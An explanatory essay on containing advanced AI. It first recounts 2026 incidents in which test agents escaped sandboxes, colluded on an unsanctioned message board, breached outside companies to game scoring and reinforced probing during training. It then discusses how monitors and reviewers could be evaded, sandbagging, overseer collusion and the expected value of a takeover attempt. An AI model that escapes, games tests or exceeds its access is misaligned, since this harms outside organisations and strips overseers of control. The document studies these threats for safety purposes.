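OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a breach that began while the company was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. The agents got onto the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded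 four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two people who work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their account. They report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

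Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. They rarely gave up, and looked for ways to cheat instead. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. The agents had misjudged the software, so the attack did not improve their scores.

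The test ran in a sandbox but without many other safeguards. OpenAI had disabled the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them. The test also lacked the instructions and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and the monitors that check a model's reasoning did not cover the test.

OpenAI had several chances to find the problem earlier:

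| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet and left messages for one another | One team noticed, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July alarm |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found |

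The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. They were looking for a way out rather than making an accidental error, and they found a new route soon after OpenAI closed the old one.

No single control ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had finished by the morning of 12 July, and activity then fell. Hugging Face also defended itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent but did not know whose agent it was.

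Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines on the company's own research network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The company began to contain the agents on 20 July, 12 days after they regained internet access.

### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations, again during testing (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the cybersecurity evaluations, some of which dated back to April, so the boundary around the models was not the one it had intended.

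*When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a news report, describes two earlier warnings. In March, developers affiliated with Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. In April, Anthropic's head of model safety received an email from the company's Mythos model, then under test, saying that the model was on the internet.

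### The September escape

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot by exploiting a configuration error. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes the internet access the model gained as limited.

The monitors were on this time, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, says OpenAI credits one of them with discovering the escape. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. It then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October.

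Monitoring probably explains much of the difference between 12 days in July and less than three hours in September. But hundreds of agents worked together in July, while the September escape involved one model, so the comparison does not measure the effect of monitoring alone.

### Limits that apply only at deployment

Even a perfect gate around every product OpenAI sells would have had no effect on either escape, because the agents were not running in those products. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

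METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned of this gap, arguing that testing a model before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. Deployment limits can cover internal use, but they cover a model in training or testing only if the company applies them there too.

Some tests can't use all the limits that a product has. A company can't find out whether a model can break into a computer if a classifier blocks the attempt. The sandbox therefore has to prevent harm that other safeguards would help prevent in a product. The model inside it may also be less safe than a released one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training.

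A gap in the boundary can do lasting damage during training, because training changes the model's weights. If a model completes a task by getting around a restriction and earns a reward, it can become more likely to get around restrictions again.

OpenAI found that attempts to probe the environment and unauthorised contact between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the July model. The company says that training reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques in the July test. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July also came from a model that had trained while the earlier gaps were open. A limit added at deployment would therefore have to contain a model that had already practised getting around limits.

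OpenAI later measured how much some of its product safeguards would have helped. When it ran models on the same cybersecurity tasks with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the test conditions mattered. However, OpenAI made the measurement itself, and part of the improvement came from instructions, which a model can disobey.

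The reduction also doesn't translate directly into fewer breaches, because the July agents did not fail independently. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds of others could then use them. If only one agent in a hundred had still been willing to attack, that agent might have made the attack possible for the rest, or the message board might never have attracted enough agents to matter.

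OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before July the company concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on its most advanced training runs. The company now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitors need about 20% as much computing power as the work they check.

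### OpenAI's rebuilt training environment

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July breach to strengthen its research environments. An 11-day pause in September gave it time for further repairs. Its models now train in what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models can practise browsing and using applications there without accessing live websites. Agents may communicate only where OpenAI has authorised it.

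The environment has several layers of isolation, so that one failure should not let an agent out. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent can get past each of two layers in 1 run out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, it gets past both in 1 run out of 10,000. But if both layers rely on the same faulty software, one flaw can open both, and the agent still gets out in 1 run out of 100. OpenAI's technical report therefore recommends controls that are independent of one another.

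OpenAI announced in August that it was designing its network so that a single compromise would not give access to the internet. The September escape seems to have needed only one configuration error, so at least part of the boundary did not yet meet that standard.

In red-teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses, OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, and it now includes this kind of search in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training may go ahead.

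That result depends on the monitors, which can have flaws too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood had earlier reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

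An offline world is also less isolated than a data centre with no physical connection to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI kept some connections for measurements, logs and authentication. In Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues that full physical separation would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost.

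### Bad engineering or capable models

Some security practitioners blame the incidents on badly built boundaries, and plenty of evidence supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, and OpenAI had misconfigured the environment that failed in September. Lowyat.NET cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who considers sandboxing harder than the public thinks, but solvable.

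The rival explanation is that the models have become too capable for isolation alone to contain them. After the July breach, Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which evaluates models' cyber abilities, said that developers do not know how to control these models reliably. He argued that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to leave the sandbox, and left anyway. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its plan therefore adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse when customers do.

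The July agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which a careful engineer checking for known weaknesses would not have found. This counts against blaming the engineering alone. But a careful engineer might still have turned on the monitors and stopped the test in June.

A simple model shows how both explanations can be partly right. Suppose that a boundary has *n* flaws, any one of which lets an agent out, and that the agent finds each with probability *f*. If the discoveries are independent, the probability of escape is

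1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 20 flaws (*n*) and a 1% chance of finding each (*f*), an agent escapes 18% of the time. A more capable agent with a 10% chance of finding each flaw escapes 88% of the time. If engineers then remove 18 of the 20 flaws, the more capable agent's rate falls to 19%, about the same as the weaker agent's rate with all 20. Those who blame the engineering expect *n* to fall close to zero with enough work, while those who blame capability expect *f* to rise faster than engineers can reduce *n*.

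If bad engineering is the main problem, a well-repaired boundary should keep holding when the company puts a stronger model inside it, and each search for flaws should find fewer than the last for the same effort. If capability is the main problem, each stronger model should find new ways through the same boundary, and escapes would become rarer only if companies also improved the models' behaviour and the monitoring.

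The best test would compare different models against the same boundary. The incidents of 2026 do not provide this comparison, because OpenAI repaired its boundaries between July and September. The September escape involved a configuration error, an ordinary and avoidable mistake, but OpenAI made it soon after a major effort to secure its research environments. Even if every such mistake is avoidable, a company may never avoid all of them, and a more capable model is more likely to find the ones that remain.

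Both sides have something to gain. Attributing the breach mainly to the power of its models makes OpenAI look less careless and advertises the models. Blame could also matter legally, since The Record notes that the breach is likely to raise questions about liability. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. A rule requiring every developer to use more than isolation would place on OpenAI's rivals some of the burdens it already bears.

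Companies that sell sandboxes and security audits benefit from the opposite belief, that customers can solve the problem by buying better boundaries. Engineers who build sandboxes also have a professional reason to think the task can be done. These interests are a reason to give the most weight to evidence that goes against its source's interests, such as OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed.

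### Why the incidents give no failure rate

A single escape proves that a present-day model can get past that particular boundary. It also rules out claim B for that boundary, because a superintelligence could do anything the July agents did. It does not show how often the office assistant, or any other agent in ordinary use, will get past its limits.

OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that figure alone is not enough to calculate a failure rate. One failure may have affected several organisations, and several failures may have affected the same one. The rate also depends on the number of runs in which failures could have happened. If there were 100 failures, the rate would be 1% over 10,000 runs but 0.001% over 10 million.

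The number of agents in the July test is roughly known. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. But these agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Some others refused, and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Counting 700 separate failures would be misleading because most followed from a few discoveries that the agents shared.

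The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. All of them occurred in 10 runs, or about 8%. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs, so they were clustered. The 8% rate applies only to the models, tasks and safeguards tested.

The failure rate in ordinary deployment could be higher or lower than in these tests. The office assistant has no instruction to find weaknesses in software, and its safeguards are normally on, so it should be less likely to attack another company. But it already has access to a bank account and an email system, so it can do harm without escaping from anything. Its failures may also be too small for anyone to notice. To estimate its failure rate, the company would have to check a sample of the assistant's own work, including payments that raised no alarm.

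## Why might no runtime limit hold a superintelligence?

The agents that escaped OpenAI's environments in 2026 used flaws that engineers could understand and fix once they found them. A superintelligence might escape in ways that people would not understand even while it was using them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about who controls the pace of AI development, cites a warning from a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established. The panel says preventing a critical incident now gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

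A stronger claim is that no runtime limit, however carefully built, could hold a superintelligence. The arguments for this claim are based on the plans a superintelligence could make, the mathematics of predicting programs, its influence on people, and its speed.

### Plans that people could not think of

Carlsmith considers "superhuman strategies" the core difficulty. These are plans for gaining power that people either could not have thought of or could not recognise as harmful while the AI carried them out. People can't block the first kind in advance or interrupt the second. A plan with both features would defeat any limit that depends on human foresight or attention.

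Ordinary plans can cause similar trouble if there are enough of them. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard could think of any one of the thief's methods, but there are too many to block in advance, and most look innocent until it is too late.

Nobody can give an example of a plan that no person could think of, so the argument has to rely on analogies, such as one from cryptography. Cipher designers had long asked whether an attacker could work out a secret key from the scrambled messages. In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could instead work out the key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. Kocher's attack was not superhuman, but a designer who had never considered timing had no defence against it, because the mathematics of the ciphers, though sound, did not include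 time.

The analogy doesn't show that every environment has such a gap. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right moves can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence, because the game has so few positions that people have examined them all. An AI that can only approve or reject one £400 invoice has almost no room for a clever plan, but it would have a great deal if it could email anyone.

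Some barriers hold even in a complicated environment because getting past them takes too much work. A 128-bit encryption key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys per second would need

2^128 / 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds

to try them all. That is about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Intelligence does not shorten a blind search. It could help only by finding a way to avoid the search, and nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcut. A large quantum computer could reduce the search to roughly 2^64 steps, but a 256-bit key would restore the margin.

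It is usually easier to exploit the people who choose and keep the keys than to break the cipher. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, note that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years.

A superintelligence can by definition make superhuman plans, so people can't keep it too weak to make them. Carlsmith adds that its exact level of ability still matters, because the defenders may have AI systems that are better than people but weaker than the superintelligence. Those systems would have a better chance of constraining it if the gap in ability were smaller.

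### Watching for a plan in progress

An overseer has an easier task than a designer because the overseer only has to recognise the plan the AI is using, rather than think of every harmful plan and block it. Carlsmith describes several reasons oversight could still fail.

One is that careful review is scarce. Suppose that reviewers check one action in 1,000, chosen at random, and that an AI needs five unchecked actions to copy itself to an outside computer. The probability that it succeeds unseen is

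0.999^5 ≈ 99.5%.

The reviewers could check everything the AI does in its first weeks, but the AI could attempt the plan so rarely that it would probably make no attempt until the full checks had ended.

Review can also be too slow. If the plan needed 1,000 actions, the same random checks would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one. But an AI that took all of them overnight would finish before a reviewer arrived in the morning.

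A superintelligence might also work against its overseers. It could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so that people choose weaker limits. If people used other AIs to help with oversight, those AIs could approve harmful actions or leave gaps in the security they were supposed to improve. This would be easier to catch if researchers could read an AI's intentions directly, but they understand little of what happens inside current models, and superhuman reasoning may be even harder to follow.

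AI overseers are cheaper and faster than people, and with enough computing power they could check far more actions. Carlsmith thinks the scarcity and slowness of human overseers are less fundamental problems than whether people can trust AI overseers. He calls an overseer "trusted" if people can assume that it is not secretly trying to undermine their safety measures.

Limits could work much better if people combined their own work with that of weaker, trusted AIs to build an overseer with superhuman abilities. The overseer could recognise plans that people can't, and find gaps in the environment before the superintelligence did. Carlsmith accepts that limits on the environment could then, in principle, block even superhuman strategies. This is the best case for claim B, that limits could hold against every strategy a superintelligence finds, but it assumes that people have already solved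 the problem of trust for some very capable systems.

There is some reason to hope such help would arrive in time. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that superintelligent-level capabilities would probably exist in other forms before strongly self-modifying AI agents emerged. If so, defenders might have powerful, narrow tools before they had to contain a powerful agent.

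An untrusted overseer, such as a second copy of the superintelligence, could collude with the AI it watches. People could restrict the messages between the two and reword the rest to disrupt hidden codes. They could also plant fake harmful actions to test whether the overseer reports them. This test works better on an overseer than on the watched AI, which can ignore nearly every opportunity to misbehave and use just one. A dishonest overseer that reports harmful actions often enough to look honest will also report some of the real attempts it wants to succeed. Carlsmith still calls this an "extremely dicey game" because the two copies might find a superhuman way to collude.

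### The proof that no program can recognise all harm

A mathematical argument seems to rule out even a trusted, superhuman overseer. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) treats a superintelligence as a program *R* that receives the state of the world as its input *D*. The program counts as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running *R* on *D* will harm people, but otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and gives the correct answer. The paper proves that no checker can do this for every program and input.

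Like Ray's proof about checking rules, this one relies on Alan Turing's result that no checker can always tell whether a program will halt. Suppose someone had a checker that could. They could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. The contrary program then runs forever if the prediction is yes and halts if it is no. When the contrary program receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong in this case and no checker can always be right.

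Alfonseca and colleagues turn the question about halting into a question about harm:

1. Suppose that Harm always answers correctly.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if *T* halts. It therefore harms people if and only if *T* halts on *I*.
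4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* halts. This would work for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

If a superintelligence can run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, and has at least one way to harm people, then it could run HaltHarm.

The proof is valid, but it does not depend on intelligence. An office computer that can run any program and operate one dangerous machine also meets the proof's assumptions, so it is uncontainable in the same sense. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these will not cause a catastrophe. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might do, not on the theorem.

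The theorem also leaves open whether someone could correctly assess one particular superintelligence. It says only that no single method works for all programs.

The undecidability result does not strictly apply to real computers either, because their memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states. If it runs for more than 2^*n* steps without new input, it must have repeated a state, and it will then repeat the same steps forever. A checker could in principle wait that long to see whether the machine halts, but this is impractical, since even 300 bits give about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

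### A gate that refuses whatever it cannot clear

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires a checker to allow every harmless program, so their proof does not apply to a gate that is permitted to block some of them.

Suppose a gate simulates each program on its input for up to a million steps. It releases the program if the simulation finishes in that time without harm, and otherwise refuses it. If *T* halts early, the simulation of HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction and the gate refuses the program. If *T* is still running after a million steps, the gate refuses HaltHarm without determining whether it would have caused harm. The gate always gives an answer, and it releases no harmful program as long as the simulation is accurate.

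The gate also refuses harmless programs. If *T* never halts, HaltHarm never harms anyone, but the gate blocks it anyway. A longer simulation would clear more programs, but any gate that always answers and never releases a harmful program must still refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it refused only finitely many, someone could list those exceptions and release them too. The gate and the list together would then be a perfect checker for harm, which the theorem rules out.

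The programs that can be checked may not be programs that anyone wants. Engineers can avoid having to check arbitrary programs by writing programs in a form that makes checking possible. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as one use of this approach. They object that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. If they are right, the gate could be safe but would block much of the work that people built the system to do, though the theorem does not establish how much.

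A runtime gate can also avoid the problem in the proof by letting HaltHarm run and blocking the harmful instruction if it comes, without having to predict whether it will. This works because the proof treats harm as one explicit instruction that a gate could easily recognise. Real harm has no such label, and the last step of a superintelligence's plan might be an ordinary email. The main difficulty is therefore recognising harm, as in Carlsmith's argument, and the theorem adds little to that argument.

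### Requiring a proof of safety

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the refusing gate into hardware. People would write a specification with AI help, and an AI that writes a program would also have to write a formal proof that the program meets it. The hardware would run the program only if it checked the proof and found it valid. People would not have to trust the AI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

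Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligence "can't do what is provably impossible". The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can take enormous effort. But a checker only has to confirm that each step follows. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker with just 300 lines of code, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People could understand this checker completely, even if they could not follow a superintelligence's proof.

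Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical devices. For example, a machine that makes DNA would operate only after a secure chip had checked a proof that the requested sequence was safe. The chip would erase its secret keys if it detected tampering. A second set of rules would control changes to the safety rules, perhaps by requiring a vote. This is partly a defence against manipulation. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so it is dangerous to give a small group too much power.

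In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli (2025) suggests a similar division of labour, which he calls "mediated control". An advanced AI would write algorithms for critical tasks instead of controlling the tasks itself. People could then examine a fixed program, which is easier than supervising an agent whose next decision they can't predict.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes what a guarantee of this kind needs:

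- A world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs.
- A safety specification, which states what must not happen.
- A verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

A gate can check some rules without a world model. For example, it can count the words in an email to check that there are fewer than 100. But whether an email breaks a rule that nobody may come to harm depends on what happens after it arrives. To verify that the office assistant follows this rule, the company would need a model of what the finance director might do after reading the assistant's emails.

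Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a case where theory greatly improved safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a deeper theoretical understanding, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theoretical models can make dangerous structures safe. But a hostile superintelligence would look for mistakes in the calculations behind its limits, a problem bridge engineers don't face.

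### What a proof leaves out

Critics reply that a proof covers only a model of the world. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. The speaker would rather work directly on listing the dangers people worry about.

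Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. He thinks that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the world. Nobody can use equations about particles to predict whether a bookkeeper will follow a piece of advice, even if physicists already know the laws that govern nearly all everyday events.

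New discoveries could also undermine a proof. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that a safety proof based on current physics may no longer hold when scientists revise the physics. Kocher's timing attack was a small example of this. Any proof of a cipher's security that ignored how long the computation took would have remained mathematically valid while an attacker recovered the key.

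Dalrymple and colleagues recognise much of this. They require the world model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution. Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, which work in a known environment. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that systems that interact with human users or the world economy may need a model built with machine learning. They warn that powerful AI is likely to create unfamiliar situations, where many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence.

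The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to some proofs than others. A proof that a payment program can't pay out more than £2,000 needs to assume little beyond working hardware and a correct record of payments. Proving that a superintelligence's economic advice will harm nobody would require an accurate model of the economy and of how people will respond to the advice. That proof would be far more valuable, but people would have much less reason to trust its assumptions.

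### Influence through useful answers

A superintelligence with no tools could still affect the world through the people who use its answers. Suppose a superintelligence replaces the office assistant, has no email or bank access, and only answers questions. Its answers are useful only if some of them change what people do. Because the superintelligence chooses its answers, it has influence over those people.

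A superintelligence that may only answer yes or no can still influence what a company does. Twenty such answers can form 2^20 different sequences, or about a million. If the company acts on each answer, the superintelligence can choose a course of action by choosing a sequence.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made a similar argument in 1993. According to the Museum of Synthetic Voices, an educational website, he thought a confined mind much faster than its captors would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also set it free. In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the idea with a game. He played a confined AI in a typed conversation, and a volunteer who was sure no AI could persuade him played the gatekeeper. The gatekeepers in the first two games let him out. This is weak evidence, because there were very few games, Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret,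 and the volunteers risked nothing serious. However, a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than a human player.

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a dilemma they take from Bostrom. Any communication with a confined superintelligence carries some risk, but complete isolation means giving up its benefits.

Influence is not the same as control, though. To escape through its answers, a superintelligence needs an answer that would lead people to release it or do something equally harmful. It also has to predict how they will react, and they must fail to notice the danger. People can make this harder by asking questions whose answers leave it little choice. If *N* different answers would pass every check, the content of its answer carries at most

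log₂ *N*

bits of influence, where one bit is a single choice between two options.

Suppose people ask a superintelligence for the prime factors of a large number. Only one set of factors is correct, and ordinary software can check the answer. If the software also puts the factors in a standard order, *N* is 1 and the superintelligence can't influence people through the content of its answer. It can still choose whether to answer and how long to take, but people can limit the effect of timing by releasing every answer at a fixed hour.

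A request for a new drug leaves a superintelligence much more choice. If 1,000 molecules would pass every test, it has about ten bits of influence over which one people make. This matters if some of those molecules have a harmful effect that the tests don't detect. A request for a national economic plan leaves even more choice, and people have no reliable way to check the answer before they act on it.

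The argument therefore shows that people can't get useful advice on open questions without also accepting some influence, but not that every useful channel allows enough influence for an escape. Nobody knows how much influence a superintelligence would need, and the amount would depend on who received its answers and what power they had.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could lose control of a superintelligence even if it meant well. Clark (2025) retells Aguirre's main analogy in *Import AI 435*. A human chief executive runs a human company but lives at one fiftieth of its speed. When she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours, or ten working weeks, pass for her staff. A one-hour meeting with her takes 50 hours of their time.

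The staff can't wait for her to answer every question, so they develop well-meaning procedures to get around her. Over time the company makes more and more decisions without her, even if nobody rebels. A factor of 50 may be too low, since Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people.

Aguirre defines meaningful human control as people being able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. The analogy with a chief executive is strongest for understanding and overriding, because the executive would need to study each decision before it took effect. If a group of agents took 500 actions per second, reviewing each one for ten seconds would require 5,000 people working at once. Ten seconds would also be far too short to understand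 a superintelligence's reasons.

The analogy is weaker on boundaries. The chief executive could tell the bank to reject any payment over £1 million without her signature, and the bank could apply this rule at full speed while she slept. The staff would have to wait for her signature unless they found another way to pay or she changed the rule.

She would have a strong reason to change the rule. The company loses 50 hours for each hour she takes to sign, and a competitor with no such rule would get ahead. Aguirre separately argues that competition and economic pressure lead people to delegate more. Speed alone does not defeat an automatic gate, but it increases the time lost to any gate that needs a human decision, and people may decide to remove those gates.

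*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates how gates could slow a fast system. In its simulation, agents choose which ideas to test as they try to improve a score, and some tests require passing a time-consuming gate. The gates increased the time a "superintelligent" agent needed from 11 units to 52, and a regular agent's time from 90 to 146. The superintelligent agent slowed proportionally more because it tried all the quick tests first and then met the time-consuming gates together. It still finished in about a third of the regular agent's time. Because the agents had no way to break or avoid a gate, the simulation shows how gates that hold would affect the pace of work, but not whether they would hold.

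### Too many problems for one controller

A related argument about how many different situations people can handle comes from the law of requisite variety, an idea from early control theory. Under this law, a controller facing problems that need different responses must have enough responses to match them. *Requisite Variety*, an essay on AI safety, concludes that people overseeing increasingly complex AI systems will have to process far more information or eventually surrender control. Mueller and Snell (2026), who define control through the "setting and getting of goals", also draw on this law and argue that people could lose control to systems far below superintelligence.

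The law applies less well to a gate that only blocks things. A lock can respond to a billion wrong keys in the same way, by staying shut. A company could limit a superintelligence's spending to £2,000 without understanding any of its purchases, but choosing which purchases would be good for the company requires a different judgement each time. Limited human attention is therefore a much greater obstacle to directing a superintelligence than to refusing it something specific.

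One reply to both arguments is that people can delegate small, fast decisions and keep the important ones. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which already make driving decisions second by second. It predicts generals will still decide which part of a battlefield a military drone should fly to. A reader objected that this assumes AI will never become better than the generals at strategy. If AI did, a general who kept making those decisions could lose to one who delegated them to AI.

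AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records another reply. People already own software that far outperforms them at particular tasks and makes many decisions for them, but owning it does not generally seem to disempower them. This is good reason to doubt that superior speed or skill is dangerous by itself. But a program that plans delivery routes does not seek more responsibility or try to persuade its owner to change its limits. The comparison would be more reassuring if people could keep a superintelligence that passive.

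In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre accepts that people might in theory control a superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding their abilities gradually. He says this would require reversing current priorities and practices almost completely.

### Barriers that fail some of the time

A barrier may affect a superintelligence's choices even if it could sometimes get past the barrier. Carlsmith compares the best option an AI has for acting against people with its best option for cooperating, both judged by the AI's own values. Suppose an attempt to seize power succeeds with probability *p*. Let *S* be the value to the AI of success, *F* the value of failure, and *C* the value of cooperation. If the AI maximises expected value, it prefers to make the attempt when

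*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*.

Suppose that *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *C* is 60. An attempt with a 90% chance of success is worth 90, which is more than *C*, so the AI makes it. If better barriers reduce its chance to 50%, the attempt is worth only 50, so the AI cooperates, even though the barriers would fail half the time if it tested them.

People could also make cooperation more attractive by offering the AI some computing power for its own purposes or promising to preserve its weights. In the example, raising *C* to 95 would prevent the attempt even without better barriers. But the AI would have to believe the offer, and Carlsmith notes that researchers make this harder when they deceive AIs in tests.

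How well barriers and rewards work depends on what the AI wants. If it values success at 10,000 instead of 100, and everything else stays the same, barriers must be almost perfect, reducing its chance of success below 0.6%. Rewards have little effect on an AI that could easily seize power and take whatever people were offering. They work better on an AI that is satisfied with a modest amount, or one that wants something soon, because taking power takes time.

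People would not know these values with any certainty, so they could not calculate how strong the barriers had to be. Carlsmith hopes that weaker AIs, kept safe by limits and rewards, could first help researchers learn to give later systems safe motives. He thinks the science of doing this will probably need to be mature by the time people build a superintelligence.

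## Can a system be bounded and still be useful?

Limits may not hold a superintelligence, so people could instead build systems that lack the abilities needed to get past them. This would be a good alternative only if such systems could still do much of what people want from a superintelligence, such as finding new medicines.

### Between useful and catastrophic

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes systems that have large effects in one chosen domain and very little effect outside it. Constraints would also limit the damage they could do within the domain. The proposal is meant for a future in which people neither slow AI development nor learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe.

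Mateusz pictures each ability, such as chemistry or persuasion, as a separate scale. Some combinations of abilities would make a catastrophe possible, and some would deliver a large part of the benefits of superintelligence. The conjecture is that a "Goldilocks Zone" lies between these two thresholds, where a system is capable enough to be very useful but not to cause a catastrophe. Such a system would have uneven abilities. It might be brilliant at chemistry but poor at persuasion, so it would not be a full superintelligence. Mateusz lists whether the zone exists as an open question.

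Nobody can measure a system's abilities exactly, so Mateusz also requires that people be able to interrupt it. This assumes that harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, which is false for some irreversible actions.

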